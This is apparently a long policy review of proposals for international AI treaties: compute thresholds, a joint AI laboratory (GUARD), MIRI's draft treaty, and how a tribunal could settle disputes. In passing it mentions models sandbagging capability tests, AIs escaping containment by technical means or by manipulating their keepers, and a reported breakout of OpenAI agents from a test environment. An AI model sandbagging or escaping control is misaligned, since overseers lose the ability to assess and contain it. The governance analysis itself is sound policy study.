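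Other remedies are more modest. A treaty could offer local authorities equipment and training, which would also let outsiders see what happens on site. Developers could save a model's weights at intervals during training so that inspectors could check how it was trained. The Party committees inside Chinese companies could enforce the rules if they cared about AI safety, although the study acknowledges that more Party control fits badly with independent regulation and carries its own risks. It warns that a state that makes its own chips has less to lose by leaving the treaty. The study is not meant to single out China, and it suggests that the United States and the leading laboratories may currently be the bigger obstacle.

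Giftson T's entry in the same sprint, summarised on Longterm Wiki, criticised the plan on other grounds, calling its licensing system inequitable and saying it was unprepared for rare, extreme events. It proposed that oversight begin in the chip factory, so that the commission could count the hardware before anyone could hide it. It also proposed a moratorium on general AI systems. Inspectors would then not have to judge which of these systems are safe, but they would still have to decide which systems count as general, and that would not be easy with current tools for analysing AI.

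### What happens when algorithms improve

A compute threshold works only as long as a given number of operations produces roughly the same ability. Ho and colleagues cite a rate at which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls tenfold every two years. If that rate continues, a training run of 1.04×10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2026 would match a 2023 run of 3.3×10<sup>26</sup>, which is about 16 times what GPT-4 used.

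Regulators could lower the threshold over time, and existing laws already provide for this. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the EU's AI Act lets the EU AI Office revise the Act's threshold, and President Biden's 2023 executive order gave the same job to the Secretary of Commerce. If a regulator reviews the threshold once a year, as Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty proposes, the capability a permitted training run can achieve grows about 3.2-fold between reviews. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months, which would limit that growth to around 20%. States could hardly hold a conference that often, so to keep up, the commission would need authority to change the threshold on its own.

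But lowering the threshold works for a limited time. Start with a ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and cut it tenfold every two years to hold ability constant:

| Years since the ban began | Threshold (FLOP) | Time for one chip to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 79 years |
| 2 | 10<sup>23</sup> | 8 years |
| 4 | 10<sup>22</sup> | 290 days |
| 8 | 10<sup>20</sup> | 3 days |
| 12 | 10<sup>18</sup> | 42 minutes |

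The chip is the one from the earlier example, running at 40% of capacity. After eight years the commission would have to supervise individual chips, and after twelve it would have to supervise even an hour or so of use on a single chip. The trend may well slow before then, and a ban on large training runs would itself slow it, because researchers test many ideas at scale. Still, the plan is supposed to last at least 20 years, and lowering the threshold is unlikely to keep it working that long.

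The alternative is to slow the improvement of algorithms. *A Narrow Path* proposes to do this partly by banning AIs that improve other AIs. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the clearest case is GPT-4 helping considerably with the development of GPT-5. People could still improve algorithms themselves, and companies could still use AI to design chips, so both software and hardware would keep advancing.

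MIRI's draft treaty goes further. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers. Article VIII of the treaty restricts research that would make frontier models more capable or more efficient, along with research into training across scattered machines or on consumer hardware. It also covers advances in making AI chips and work on kinds of AI other than machine learning. These rules address the cause of the problem and would also make the 100-site evasion harder, but they are far more intrusive. Inspectors can count chips, but a better algorithm may begin as a few pages of mathematics, and to suppress it a government would have to read a lot of other people's research.

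### What else a limit could measure

Computing power is a proxy for an AI system's ability, and training is only part of the computing a system uses. Miotti accepted that models that use more computation to answer a question are a problem for a regime based on training runs. *A Narrow Path* therefore adds a second trigger. Regulators would test AI systems on the same tasks as human remote workers, and a system that outperformed the workers would be treated as having crossed the compute threshold, however little computation had gone into it.

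The remote-worker test is a sensible addition because it is based on what a system can do. But a regulator can run it only once there is a system to test, and by then the dangerous part of training may be over. A model might also "sandbag", meaning perform worse in a test than it could, as the reviewer of Giftson T's entry pointed out. The test is therefore best used as a backstop to a compute limit that applies in advance.

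AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers other limits for American companies. One would cap the capability of the AIs they may use to automate AI research. In practice, a company could use only models that had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. This rule is easier to check than a ban on AIs improving AIs because it depends on a date. It would slow but not stop the feedback between one generation of models and the next.

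The same proposal treats all such measures as imperfect substitutes for limiting risk directly, and would ideally set a maximum level of risk for outside assessors to enforce. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, aims to keep the frequency of reactor core damage below one in 10,000 per year. Engineers can estimate that frequency because they understand how reactors fail. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an advanced AI system, and AI Futures Project accepts that a risk limit, its preferred option, needs more preparation. For now, an international commission could enforce a limit on operations or dates with much less argument than a limit on risk.

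### A network of national institutes

States could also try to manage without a strong commission. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a treaty that would rely on AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. The institutes would set the compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it. They would examine models above the threshold during training, with access to their inner workings, while accredited private firms audited the developer's security and management. No international laboratory would be exempt.

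Much of such a network already exists. The British and American institutes have jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a network could start work sooner than a new commission. Experts in the institutes could also revise a threshold faster than a conference of diplomats. But the UK institute has stated that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The review also discusses Luca Righetti's argument that a model able to answer questions about biology cannot necessarily help a novice make a weapon. An institute could therefore find worrying results and still lack the evidence to persuade its government to stop a valuable project.

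In the 10,000-chip case, the host country's institute would judge the run and the host government would have to pause it. States would keep final responsibility for enforcement, even if international inspectors helped to reduce suspicion. If the host refused, there would be no standing body to take up the case. Foreign institutes might also be unable to check the finding, because the most sensitive tests require access and security clearances that a country may give only to its own institute. China had no official national institute when the review appeared in March 2025, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work.

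The network of institutes is good at technical work but weak on enforcement, which the commission is meant to help with. The two could be combined fairly easily, with the institutes testing models and the commission checking the institutes.

### MIRI's stricter agency

MIRI's agreement sets lower limits than most proposals and gives its agency wider authority. Besides the limits on training, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists a ban on post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The agreement covers any cluster equivalent to at least 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 of them equal roughly 48 to 160 home computers. ControlAI's compute licence starts at about six times the capacity of 16 H100s.

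The low limits make evasion harder, because the company in the example would need at least 667 sites to keep each one below the threshold, compared with 100 under ControlAI's rule. The limits also bring many universities and ordinary businesses under supervision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* justifies this burden by noting that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that even a 10% chance would call for a serious response.

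MIRI's draft treaty would also shift the burden of proof to developers. Article II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats development that breaks the limits without the agency's authorisation as an attempt to build superintelligence. The agency would not have to establish what the company intended or what the model could do. Aaron Scher, who presented MIRI's proposal in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI from dangerous AI. The presumption would spare the agency from having to make that distinction, but it would sometimes catch harmless projects.

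When a host state refuses to act, MIRI's treaty provides for a dispute process and then for "protective actions" by other parties. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the dispute process is meant to minimize unnecessary actions. It would also deny states outside the treaty the right to unsupervised ownership or operation of chips that could lead to superintelligence. Parties need not enforce the ban on outsiders, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. This explains what would follow a refusal more fully than Miotti's general reference to sanctions, but it is also more likely to deter governments from signing.

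Both designs postpone the difficult decision of when to lift the limits. MIRI's limits would last until adequate safeguards exist. Miotti described the 20 years in A Narrow Path as a "forcing function" for checking whether the proposed measures would hold that long, and thought states might finish the work sooner. The 20 years is therefore not a fixed end date, and somebody would have to judge when the science is good enough.

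It would make sense to let the commission's experts tighten the rules quickly but to require the parties' consent before anyone relaxes them. If the experts lower a threshold too far, they delay some useful research and can correct the mistake at the next review, but if they lift the ban too early, they may not get the chance to correct it.

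## What would the joint laboratory do, and why should it have rights that others lack?

The Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) is the only one of the three bodies that would build AI. States would run it jointly, with competitors banned. Its research would presumably contribute to the third phase of *A Narrow Path*, the attempt to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

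The plan's executive summary does not set GUARD's budget, staffing, security rules or compute limit. It is unclear how members would share the results, or whether the commission could order GUARD to stop an experiment. Without that authority over it, GUARD would judge its own safety, which was the main weakness of MAGIC.

The summary is clearer about superintelligence, which Phase 0 is meant to stop "anyone" from developing for 20 years. On a plain reading, that includes GUARD. Only GUARD could then build systems that are too powerful for companies to build but fall short of superintelligence. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty works this way. Above one limit, only a joint laboratory may train models, and above a second limit, 250 times higher, no one may. It is uncertain whether GUARD would have the same limits, but someone outside the laboratory would have to keep lowering any upper limit as algorithms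 improved.

A commenter in the forum discussion of the plan suggested that GUARD raise money as companies do, by selling shares and subscriptions. They thought this would make the industry more willing to accept the plan and help GUARD work faster. Subscriptions to finished systems could reasonably cover some of the costs. Selling shares would be a mistake, because the reason for giving one laboratory a monopoly is to let it take its time, and investors would want it to grow.

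### The case for a monopoly

Andrea Miotti, the plan's lead author, made the case for a joint laboratory most fully in 2023, when it was still called MAGIC. Miotti and Wasil argued that a global compute cap would let the laboratory study how to control advanced AI without racing anyone. It would hire researchers from around the world and distribute the benefits of safe systems globally. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the best people to come because no other employer could offer the same research and resources.

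Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, separately reached similar conclusions in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He argues that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher today each help only one project, which may not be the most advanced. A single project with a long lead could also slow down when it found a safety problem. Smaller rivals would have less reason to neglect safety, since they could not catch up even by ignoring it altogether.

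The third part of the case is that a laboratory gives states a reason to join. David Wood, on the blog dw2, proposes that countries which give up some of their own AI ambitions receive a guaranteed share of what permitted AI produces. The two-state race described earlier shows how far this could go. Suppose a joint laboratory that succeeds gives each state +5, half of what a lone winner gets. Suppose also that, without a race, its chance of causing a disaster is two-fifths of a lone builder's, which means 8% in the eyes of the worried government and 2% in the eyes of the less worried one. The invented scores are then:

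| Outcome | Worried government | Less worried government |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 |
| The joint laboratory builds | −3.4 | +2.9 |
| It builds alone while the other holds back | −12 | +4.5 |
| Both build | −25 | −6 |

The worried government would prefer a ban with no laboratory, and would accept the laboratory only if the likely alternative was a race. The less worried government prefers the laboratory to a ban, so the laboratory gives it an incentive to cooperate. But it would do better still by building alone while the other held back, and only a penalty worth more than 1.6 points would change its mind. Sanctions would therefore still be needed, though the laboratory could allow them to be smaller.

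How the laboratory shares its benefits would affect who joins. Every member could get the same licence to use what the laboratory produces, or each member's rights could depend on what it put in. The second rule suits investors, but it would offer very little to a poor country whose main contribution is a promise not to build. To get wide compliance, a treaty needs something closer to equal licences.

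Brundage also arranges several forms of sharing roughly from safest to riskiest. The laboratory could use its best system to work on problems such as disease and publish the answers. It could give people limited remote access to that system, or freer access to weaker ones. It could install weaker models in secure data centres abroad. Finally, it could publish a model's weights, which nobody could take back. A member that received only published answers would still benefit, but would depend heavily on the laboratory's choice of problems.

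### An exemption from a safety rule

Critics saw a dilemma in MAGIC's exemption from the compute limit. If the limit is low enough to exceed safely, states will want to exceed it for their own projects, but if exceeding it could be fatal, the laboratory should not do so either. The critics also thought the exemption would be hard to defend politically, because people may accept a limit that applies to everyone much more readily than one that exempts a group they do not control.

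Another reason for doubt, according to Wood, is that a laboratory can lose control even without rivals. Supposedly secure biological laboratories have a long history of leaks, and an AI might escape by technical means or by manipulating its keepers. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, so plentiful money and expertise evidently do not guarantee containment.

The dilemma does not apply to every system, because the danger of some systems depends on who builds them and how. A model might be reasonably safe in a sealed facility whose staff have years to study it, yet dangerous if a company connected it to the internet within weeks. An exemption makes sense for systems like these. But the critics are right about any system that could defeat all containment, so the laboratory needs a limit on what it builds that it cannot raise by itself.

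Other drafts have such a ceiling. On a plain reading, CIGI's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* bans extreme-risk AI even in its joint laboratory until safety measures are good enough. The treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is stricter. Its provisions for supervised activity cover only kinds of AI that stay far from superintelligence.

The laboratory could also do much useful work before it trained anything new. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, now work either within AI companies or on openly available models that are somewhat less advanced. Brundage suggests that a joint project could give outside scientists secure access to the most capable models. GUARD could begin by giving them access to existing models, and ask permission to train new ones only when it could name a question that it could not answer by studying those.

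If it did ask, someone would have to decide how much risk was acceptable. Brundage wants experts, governments and the public to debate this, and offers a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe as an example of a limit they might consider. In the scoring example, a government that looks only at its expected gain would back the laboratory at any risk below about 4.8%, nearly 50,000 times Brundage's figure. The gap comes partly from the invented numbers, which make extinction only ten times as bad as winning is good. Even so, governments that stand to gain from the laboratory should not set its risk limit alone.

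### Power in one place

A laboratory with the world's most capable AI could give whoever controls it enormous power. Wood calls this the "Oligarch Control Problem" in a December 2025 outline, warning that a few people who control systems close to human-level general AI might hoard the benefits or attack one another. Wood thinks even people who aren't bad might do this, because each would have reason to fear being overtaken. Wood was writing mainly about the owners of AI systems, but the directors of an international laboratory could face the same temptation. At the November 2024 webinar on *A Narrow Path*, an audience member asked who these guardians would be and how anyone would choose them. Wood later published the question without an answer.

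Brundage accepts that a badly designed joint project could make matters worse. The proposed remedy is to keep the machines in one place but spread decisions about them among many people, much as governments let an electricity company have a monopoly but regulate whom it must serve. The most important decisions would need approval from more people. Some could go to randomly chosen members of the public, who would have no national project to protect. This would also help address the danger that a state with a secret AI programme could use its vote to slow the laboratory down while it caught up.

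Outsiders would also need to know what the laboratory was doing. Brundage wants clear rules about who can change a model's behaviour, strong protection for whistleblowers, and the removal of leaders if an investigation shows it is necessary. These are sensible requirements for any AI developer, but they matter more for a monopoly because its users and staff cannot leave for a competitor.

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* would give states a more direct check. It proposes an international organisation that would concentrate most of the computing power for advanced AI in a few secure facilities. States could halt dangerous activity there through shared off-switches or, in extreme cases, by intervening alone. The organisation could in turn cut off access to the computers and models it controls.

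The off-switches are a better idea than unilateral intervention. If a state uses one without good reason, the laboratory loses some time, whereas a state that can start a dangerous run alone may cause irreversible harm. It is therefore safe to give more people the right to stop a run than the right to start one. Unilateral intervention is much riskier because it could mean a cyberattack or even a military strike on a building full of other countries' scientists. It would also favour the strongest states, which are already the most likely to dominate the laboratory.

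The case for giving GUARD a monopoly is stronger if the alternative is today's industry, where a handful of companies hold the same power with less public control, than if the alternative is a moratorium with no exemptions.

### Keeping secrets among many nationalities

A joint laboratory would employ people whose governments spy on one another. In the Manhattan Project, the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos with the British mission, and American officials relied on Britain's vetting. An AI laboratory that included both the United States and China would find it much harder to guard against spies than two wartime allies did.

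Mixed nationality is already normal in AI research. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) looked at the 100 most-cited researchers who list machine learning as their field on Google Scholar, and found that 87 either came from a country other than the US and China or worked in one. This measure is broad, since it counts a French researcher who has spent twenty years in California. But the finding suggests that a laboratory that hired only citizens of one country would turn away much of the best talent.

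A model's weights are harder to steal unnoticed than a new training method because they take up so much data. A trillion weights at two bytes each come to two terabytes, which would take 23 days to copy over a connection limited to one megabyte per second, and engineers can watch for such a transfer. A new training method might fit on a single page, which a scientist can memorize.

Brundage would put security first for this reason. The project would start by designing secure chips and data centres, because today's largest AI data centres are insecure and the secure ones are presumably much smaller. It would aim for level 5, the highest level of protection for weights in a RAND framework. To protect ideas, the project would try dividing knowledge among teams, so that one leaker could reveal only part of it. Brundage is unsure this would work, because too many divisions could make it impossible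 for outsiders to trust the project. If this approach failed, the project would have to depend on having more computing power than anyone who stole its ideas.

The commission would help the laboratory a great deal here, because a stolen training method is much less useful to a group that cannot assemble enough chips to use it. Stolen weights are more dangerous, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. A sensible rule would therefore protect weights most strictly and accept that some ideas will leak.

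Security also creates a political problem. Brundage suggests that, if the US government were involved, the US National Security Agency might regularly attack the project's defences to test them. Other members could reasonably ask whether the agency would report everything it found. Inspectors from several countries could run separate tests, but each would then learn something about the weak points.

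### Three later designs

People now use the label "CERN for AI" for projects with very different purposes. Duncan Cass-Beggs, Matthew da Mota and Abhiram Reddy of CIGI, a Canadian think tank, published design considerations for a joint laboratory in October 2025. According to the business publisher PYMNTS, they consider a world in which countries might coordinate ambitiously on AI risk, and begin with why countries might choose a shared laboratory.

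The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, published a month later and hosted by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, addresses a different worry. It is written for "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and resources but too little scale to compete alone. According to the blueprint, the United States had AI computing power equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in October 2025, China had 231,000, and the rest of the G7 together had 79,000. Bridge powers that rely on foreign AI risk losing access to it or handing over sensitive data. If they avoid it, their economies and armed forces may fall behind.

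The blueprint proposes a partnership that builds competitive models of its own. It projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. Twenty equal partners would each pay about $1.4 billion for one of both, which looks affordable. The blueprint also acknowledges that other forecasts put a 2028 cluster in the hundreds of billions. At $200 billion, each partner's share of the cluster alone would be $10 billion. The partners would also have to keep paying because their competitors would continue to advance, a problem that a laboratory with a monopoly would not have.

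Brundage's version has a much more ambitious goal than GUARD or the blueprint. After improving security, the project would speed up safety research and agree on a plan for further development. It would then take AI well beyond human intelligence and distribute the results. Companies could test one another's models for faults before pooling their best methods. If safety research took too long, the project would slow down, but Brundage concedes that outside competition might limit how long it could wait.

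| | Purpose | Exclusivity | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD | AI under human control | Ban on competitors | Unclear |
| CIGI | Reduce the risks of highly advanced AI | Sole right to very high-risk AI, under CIGI's framework convention | Unclear |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Competitive models and independence for bridge powers | None | Prefer computers that members own, on their own territory |
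| Brundage | Superhuman AI for global civilian use | Grows into the leading project; rivals may become illegal later | Highest protection for weights; perhaps divided knowledge |

The blueprint would do the least to end the race, since it would add a well-funded competitor. Its supporters hope that the partnership's higher standards would attract researchers and push other laboratories to improve. This could happen, but the partnership would also be under pressure to keep up with those laboratories. The blueprint says that the partnership's models would strengthen members' military capabilities, so a rival government would have reason to see the partnership as a threat.

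Other proposals fall between these designs. Belfield's (2025) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership of American allies and private companies that would start with a pilot, then absorb the remaining projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* favours a European project with one hub for researchers and up to five for computing. The project would publish when it could do so responsibly, and share benefits with participating governments and businesses. Chatham House describes a more modest role for a CERN for AI, which could arrange access to companies' models so that independent researchers could compare the models' safety. This work would not require a monopoly and could start much sooner.

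Few of these proposals spell out the terms of a treaty. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a treaty written in plain English because most plans of this size are very general, but its author does not intend to continue the work.

### What CERN's history supports

CERN began as a way to stop European physicists leaving for better-equipped American laboratories. According to Seifert's essay on CERN's founding, the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi had promoted a shared particle accelerator for years before a French proposal for a joint laboratory in December 1949. In June 1950, the American Nobel laureate Isidor Rabi brought a resolution to UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural body. The twelve founding states took more than four years to get from the French proposal to a ratified convention.

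According to Seifert, the United States backed CERN partly to bring West Germany into European science and partly to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. A laboratory with accelerators but no reactors would keep Europe's physicists busy with research that had little military use. These claims about American motives warrant some caution, because Seifert supports a CERN for AI, spent about 20 hours on the research and at one point confuses neutrons with neutrinos. CERN's convention does forbid military work, and it requires the laboratory to make its results generally available.

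CERN's history is a poor precedent for GUARD. CERN's founders chose to share the part of nuclear science that was least useful for weapons, but GUARD would have states share the AI research that is most dangerous and most valuable. Amaldi turned down a professorship in Chicago in 1946 because of the secrecy around physics there, so he might well have refused a job in a laboratory where teams could not discuss their work. GUARD would also need the leading countries to join and close their competing projects, whereas the leading country in CERN's field stayed outside it and kept its own laboratories.

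CERN is a better precedent for the blueprint, whose members, like CERN's, are middle-sized countries that want to share costs and bring researchers home. But CERN was slow to start, and a similar delay would be a problem even for the blueprint. At the rate that Ho and colleagues cite, the computing needed for a given level of AI performance would fall about 180-fold in four and a half years. The costs and dangers that a laboratory was designed around could therefore change greatly before it opened.

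### Is a joint laboratory worth pursuing?

Some advocates of AI treaties think a CERN for AI is a distraction. They distinguish three things people may want from one. The first is a pause in which the leading companies merge their work into one project. This could greatly improve safety, but the advocates think the companies would never accept it. The second is a new public laboratory that tries to catch up with those companies. Governments may well fund one, especially in Europe, but it would probably stay behind the leaders and do little to restrain them. The third is a centre for safety research, which would have no power to make companies use its findings.

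On this view, the main things lacking are political will and enforcement, so governments should first agree on limits that nobody may cross and then create an inspectorate to check them. The ozone treaties are a precedent for this order. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states in general terms to protecting the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol added binding controls two years later. Creating new institutions is also easier than merging fierce competitors.

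Some evidence suggests that the leading companies are more open to a merger than these critics assume. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate for a pause if every other major AI company was willing to join. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) records that he answered "I think so" and spoke of an old dream of scientific collaboration as AGI approached. But the question took for granted the hardest part, which is getting everyone else to agree.

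Brundage suggests two ways to get there. Companies could commit computing power in small steps so that none takes a large risk at once. For example, one could give 1%, a second could match it, and the first could then go to 3%. Companies could also sign contracts that take effect only when enough others have signed. Both methods are promising for joint safety work but less convincing for a merger, because a company that has given up 3% of its computing power can still compete with the other 97%.

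The criticism applies most to the blueprint, the catch-up laboratory these advocates have in mind. It is weaker against *A Narrow Path*, because ControlAI would create GUARD only after national prohibitions are in place. Enforcement is clearly more urgent if dangerous systems could arrive within a few years. Over 20 years, research matters more, because limits that last until AI is safe will never end unless somebody does that research. Ordinary universities and companies could do much of it below the compute threshold. The need for GUARD depends on how much of the research requires more powerful systems, and the safest way to find out is to let the commission's inspectors start work before the laboratory does.

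## How would the tribunal settle disputes?

The International AI Tribunal might have to decide whether a state had hidden a training run, as the commission alleged, or what share of the joint laboratory's results a member should receive. The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* does not mention the tribunal. It is unclear which disputes the tribunal could hear, who could bring them, how states would choose its judges, whether its rulings would be binding, and what would happen if a state ignored a ruling. Existing international courts handle these matters in different ways, and some of their arrangements have failed badly.

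### Whether a state can refuse to be sued

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both sides have consented. They can consent case by case or through a clause in a treaty. A state can also declare in advance that it accepts the court's "compulsory jurisdiction" over disputes with other states that have done the same. Despite the name, a state can attach conditions to its declaration or withdraw it.

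In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for arming the contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. Three days earlier, the US government had announced that its 1946 declaration accepting the court's compulsory jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American states. The court held that the change came too late, because the declaration required six months' notice. The United States then stopped taking part, ended its acceptance in October 1985, and lost the case in June 1986.

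The notice period allowed the case to continue, but the United States could leave the court without giving up anything else. The tribunal would be in a stronger position if its jurisdiction came from the AI treaty itself, since a state would then have to abandon the whole treaty, including any share in the joint laboratory, to avoid being sued. Cases already filed should also continue after a state leaves. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, but many international cases last longer than that.

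Powerful states would be reluctant to accept compulsory jurisdiction. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only the UK currently accepts it at the ICJ. States might be more willing to accept a tribunal that could rule on training runs and inspections but not on AI policy in general. Bayer (2025), who argues for an international AI organisation led by the EU, would likewise limit its mandate to the risks of the most advanced systems so that more states could agree on it.

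The treaty must also specify who can sue. If only states can, many violations may never reach the tribunal, because governments are reluctant to accuse one another. The Chemical Weapons Convention has let any member demand a surprise inspection of another since 1997, and no member has ever done so. The commission should therefore be able to bring cases itself, as the European Commission does against EU members. Developers may also have fair complaints when the commission stops their training runs, but thousands of them could overwhelm a small court, so it would be better to send them to national courts first.

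### Who appoints the judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the compulsory system that the ICJ lacks. By joining, a member accepts that others can sue it, and a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Until 2019 the loser could appeal to an Appellate Body of seven people, three of whom heard each case.

But the members appointed those seven by consensus, so any one member could block an appointment. The United States, which complained that the body was exceeding its powers, began blocking appointments in the 2010s. By December 2019 only one person was left, which was too few to hear an appeal, and that person's term ended a year later. By early 2025, 130 members had proposed more than 80 times to start filling the seats, and the United States had refused each time.

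A country that loses a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because the appeals body has no judges. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after losing a case the EU brought against its ban on exporting nickel ore. Some WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but this does not bind the others.

WTO members could not refuse to be sued or block a ruling, so the easiest way left to resist was to block the appointment of judges, which any one member could do. The AI tribunal would face the same pressure if its jurisdiction were compulsory, and the stakes would be higher. Electing judges by majority would stop a single state from blocking them. ICJ judges, for example, need a majority in both the General Assembly and the Security Council, and the veto does not apply. They also stay in office until they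 are replaced. That rule might have kept the WTO's Appellate Body working for years, though it would not have addressed the American complaint that the judges were overreaching. Great powers may never join a tribunal that nobody can restrain, so the parties might reasonably keep a power to overturn its interpretations by a large majority.

### What happens when a state ignores a ruling

The UN Charter obliges states to comply with ICJ rulings in their own cases, but a state that wins can only ask the Security Council to enforce them. Nicaragua tried this in October 1986 after winning a case against the United States, and the United States vetoed the resolution. The same month, a new US law gave the contras another $100 million. UN members promised again to comply with ICJ rulings in Chapter II of the 2024 Pact for the Future, but the pact sets no penalty for breaking that promise.

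States do obey many ICJ rulings, including ones that go against their interests. Libya withdrew from the Aouzou Strip within four months of the court awarding it to Chad in 1994. But both countries had agreed to take that dispute to court, and a state caught secretly training a dangerous system would be much less willing to do so.

A country that wins a dispute at the WTO can get permission to retaliate with trade barriers. Brazil won this right over American cotton subsidies in 2009, and the United States paid it $147 million a year not to use it. Antigua and Barbuda won a similar right in 2007, worth $21 million a year, in a dispute over online gambling. The right did it little good, because a country of about 100,000 people can hardly hurt the United States by restricting trade. A tribunal that left enforcement to the winner would protect large states much better than small ones.

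The EU has a better method, which is to fine states that disobey its Court of Justice. In July 2017 the court ordered Poland to stop logging in the Białowieża forest while a case was pending. Poland kept logging until November, when the court threatened a fine of at least €100,000 a day. Fines don't always work. Poland later kept the Turów coal mine open despite a fine of €500,000 a day. When it refused to pay, the European Commission deducted about €68 million from Poland's EU funds.

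Poland could not avoid the deduction because the EU already owed it money. The joint laboratory could give the tribunal similar leverage if the treaty let judges suspend a state's share of the laboratory's results. This would work only once the laboratory had produced results that states wanted. Until then, withholding access to advanced chips would be more effective, at least against states that cannot make their own.

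### A thirty-day training run

International courts usually take years to decide a case. Suppose a state files a complaint on the first day of the training run described earlier, which uses 10,000 chips and reaches about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in thirty days. The speed of some real proceedings, and of the procedure in MIRI's draft, suggests how far the run would get before a decision.

| Step | Time after the complaint | FLOP completed by then |
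|---|---|---|
| ICJ's interim order in Germany's LaGrand case, 1999 | 1 day | 3.5×10<sup>23</sup> |
| Deadline for the accused state's explanation, in MIRI's draft | 5 days | 1.7×10<sup>24</sup> |
| ICJ's order to Russia to halt its invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | 18 days | 6.2×10<sup>24</sup> |
| ICJ's interim order in the Nicaragua case, 1984 | 31 days | Run complete |
| ICJ's final judgment in the Nicaragua case, 1986 | 809 days | Enough time for almost 27 such runs |

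Interim orders, which tell a party what to do while a case is pending, can therefore be fast enough. In March 1999 Germany asked the ICJ to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, and the judges ordered a stay the next day. Arizona executed him hours later anyway. In 2001 the court held that its interim orders are binding, but Russia ignored the one it received in 2022. A quick order from the tribunal would help only if the national regulator or whoever controls the chips could carry it out.

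Judges would also have to decide how much evidence of danger justifies an order. In November 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield. The tribunal answered within 24 days. It did not find the matter urgent enough to stop the plant, but told the two governments to cooperate and exchange information. If the AI tribunal used the same test, it might refuse to halt a training run because no one could say when the run would become dangerous.

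An even closer precedent is the litigation over CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a black hole that could destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that opponents asked the European Court of Human Rights for an interim order, and the court refused in a brief email without giving reasons. Physicists had strong arguments that the collider was safe, so the refusal was probably right, but it offers no guidance for cases in which experts are seriously divided. The AI treaty would have to set its own standard for such cases. It could require a pause whenever the commission's experts could not rule out that a run would exceed a legal limit.

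Swiss courts dismissed another of the suits because a treaty gives CERN immunity. Opponents in Germany also failed to make their government use its CERN membership to keep the machine from running at full power. States normally give international organisations this kind of immunity, so the joint laboratory would probably have it too. The laboratory would be the most powerful AI developer in the world, and it might also be the hardest to sue unless the treaty let the tribunal hear complaints against it.

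Automatic suspension would make an urgent hearing unnecessary. A company that loses a US federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office, and if it does so promptly, the agency must usually stop work on the contract until the office decides, which takes at most 100 days. An AI treaty could likewise pause a contested training run as soon as someone filed a complaint. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they could resume later and lose little except time. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, leaving all 10,000 chips idle for ten days would cost $7.2 million.

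The larger danger is that a rival could file one complaint after another to hold a competitor back. The treaty could reserve automatic suspension for complaints that the commission supports, or make a state that files a baseless complaint pay for the idle chips. Requiring the commission's support seems more reliable, because a rich government might be willing to pay $7.2 million for a ten-day lead.

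### Acting before a ruling

Article XI of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sends disputes to the executive council of the agency that runs the treaty, rather than to a court. A state with a concern notifies the state it suspects, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the council can approve an inspection, and the host must grant access within 24 hours. The council can then demand closer monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

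This is much faster than any court, although the example run would have passed the draft's own limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP before the five days ended. The inspection rules could also cause delays, because both the accused state and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors. Agreeing on a list in advance, as the draft suggests, would help.

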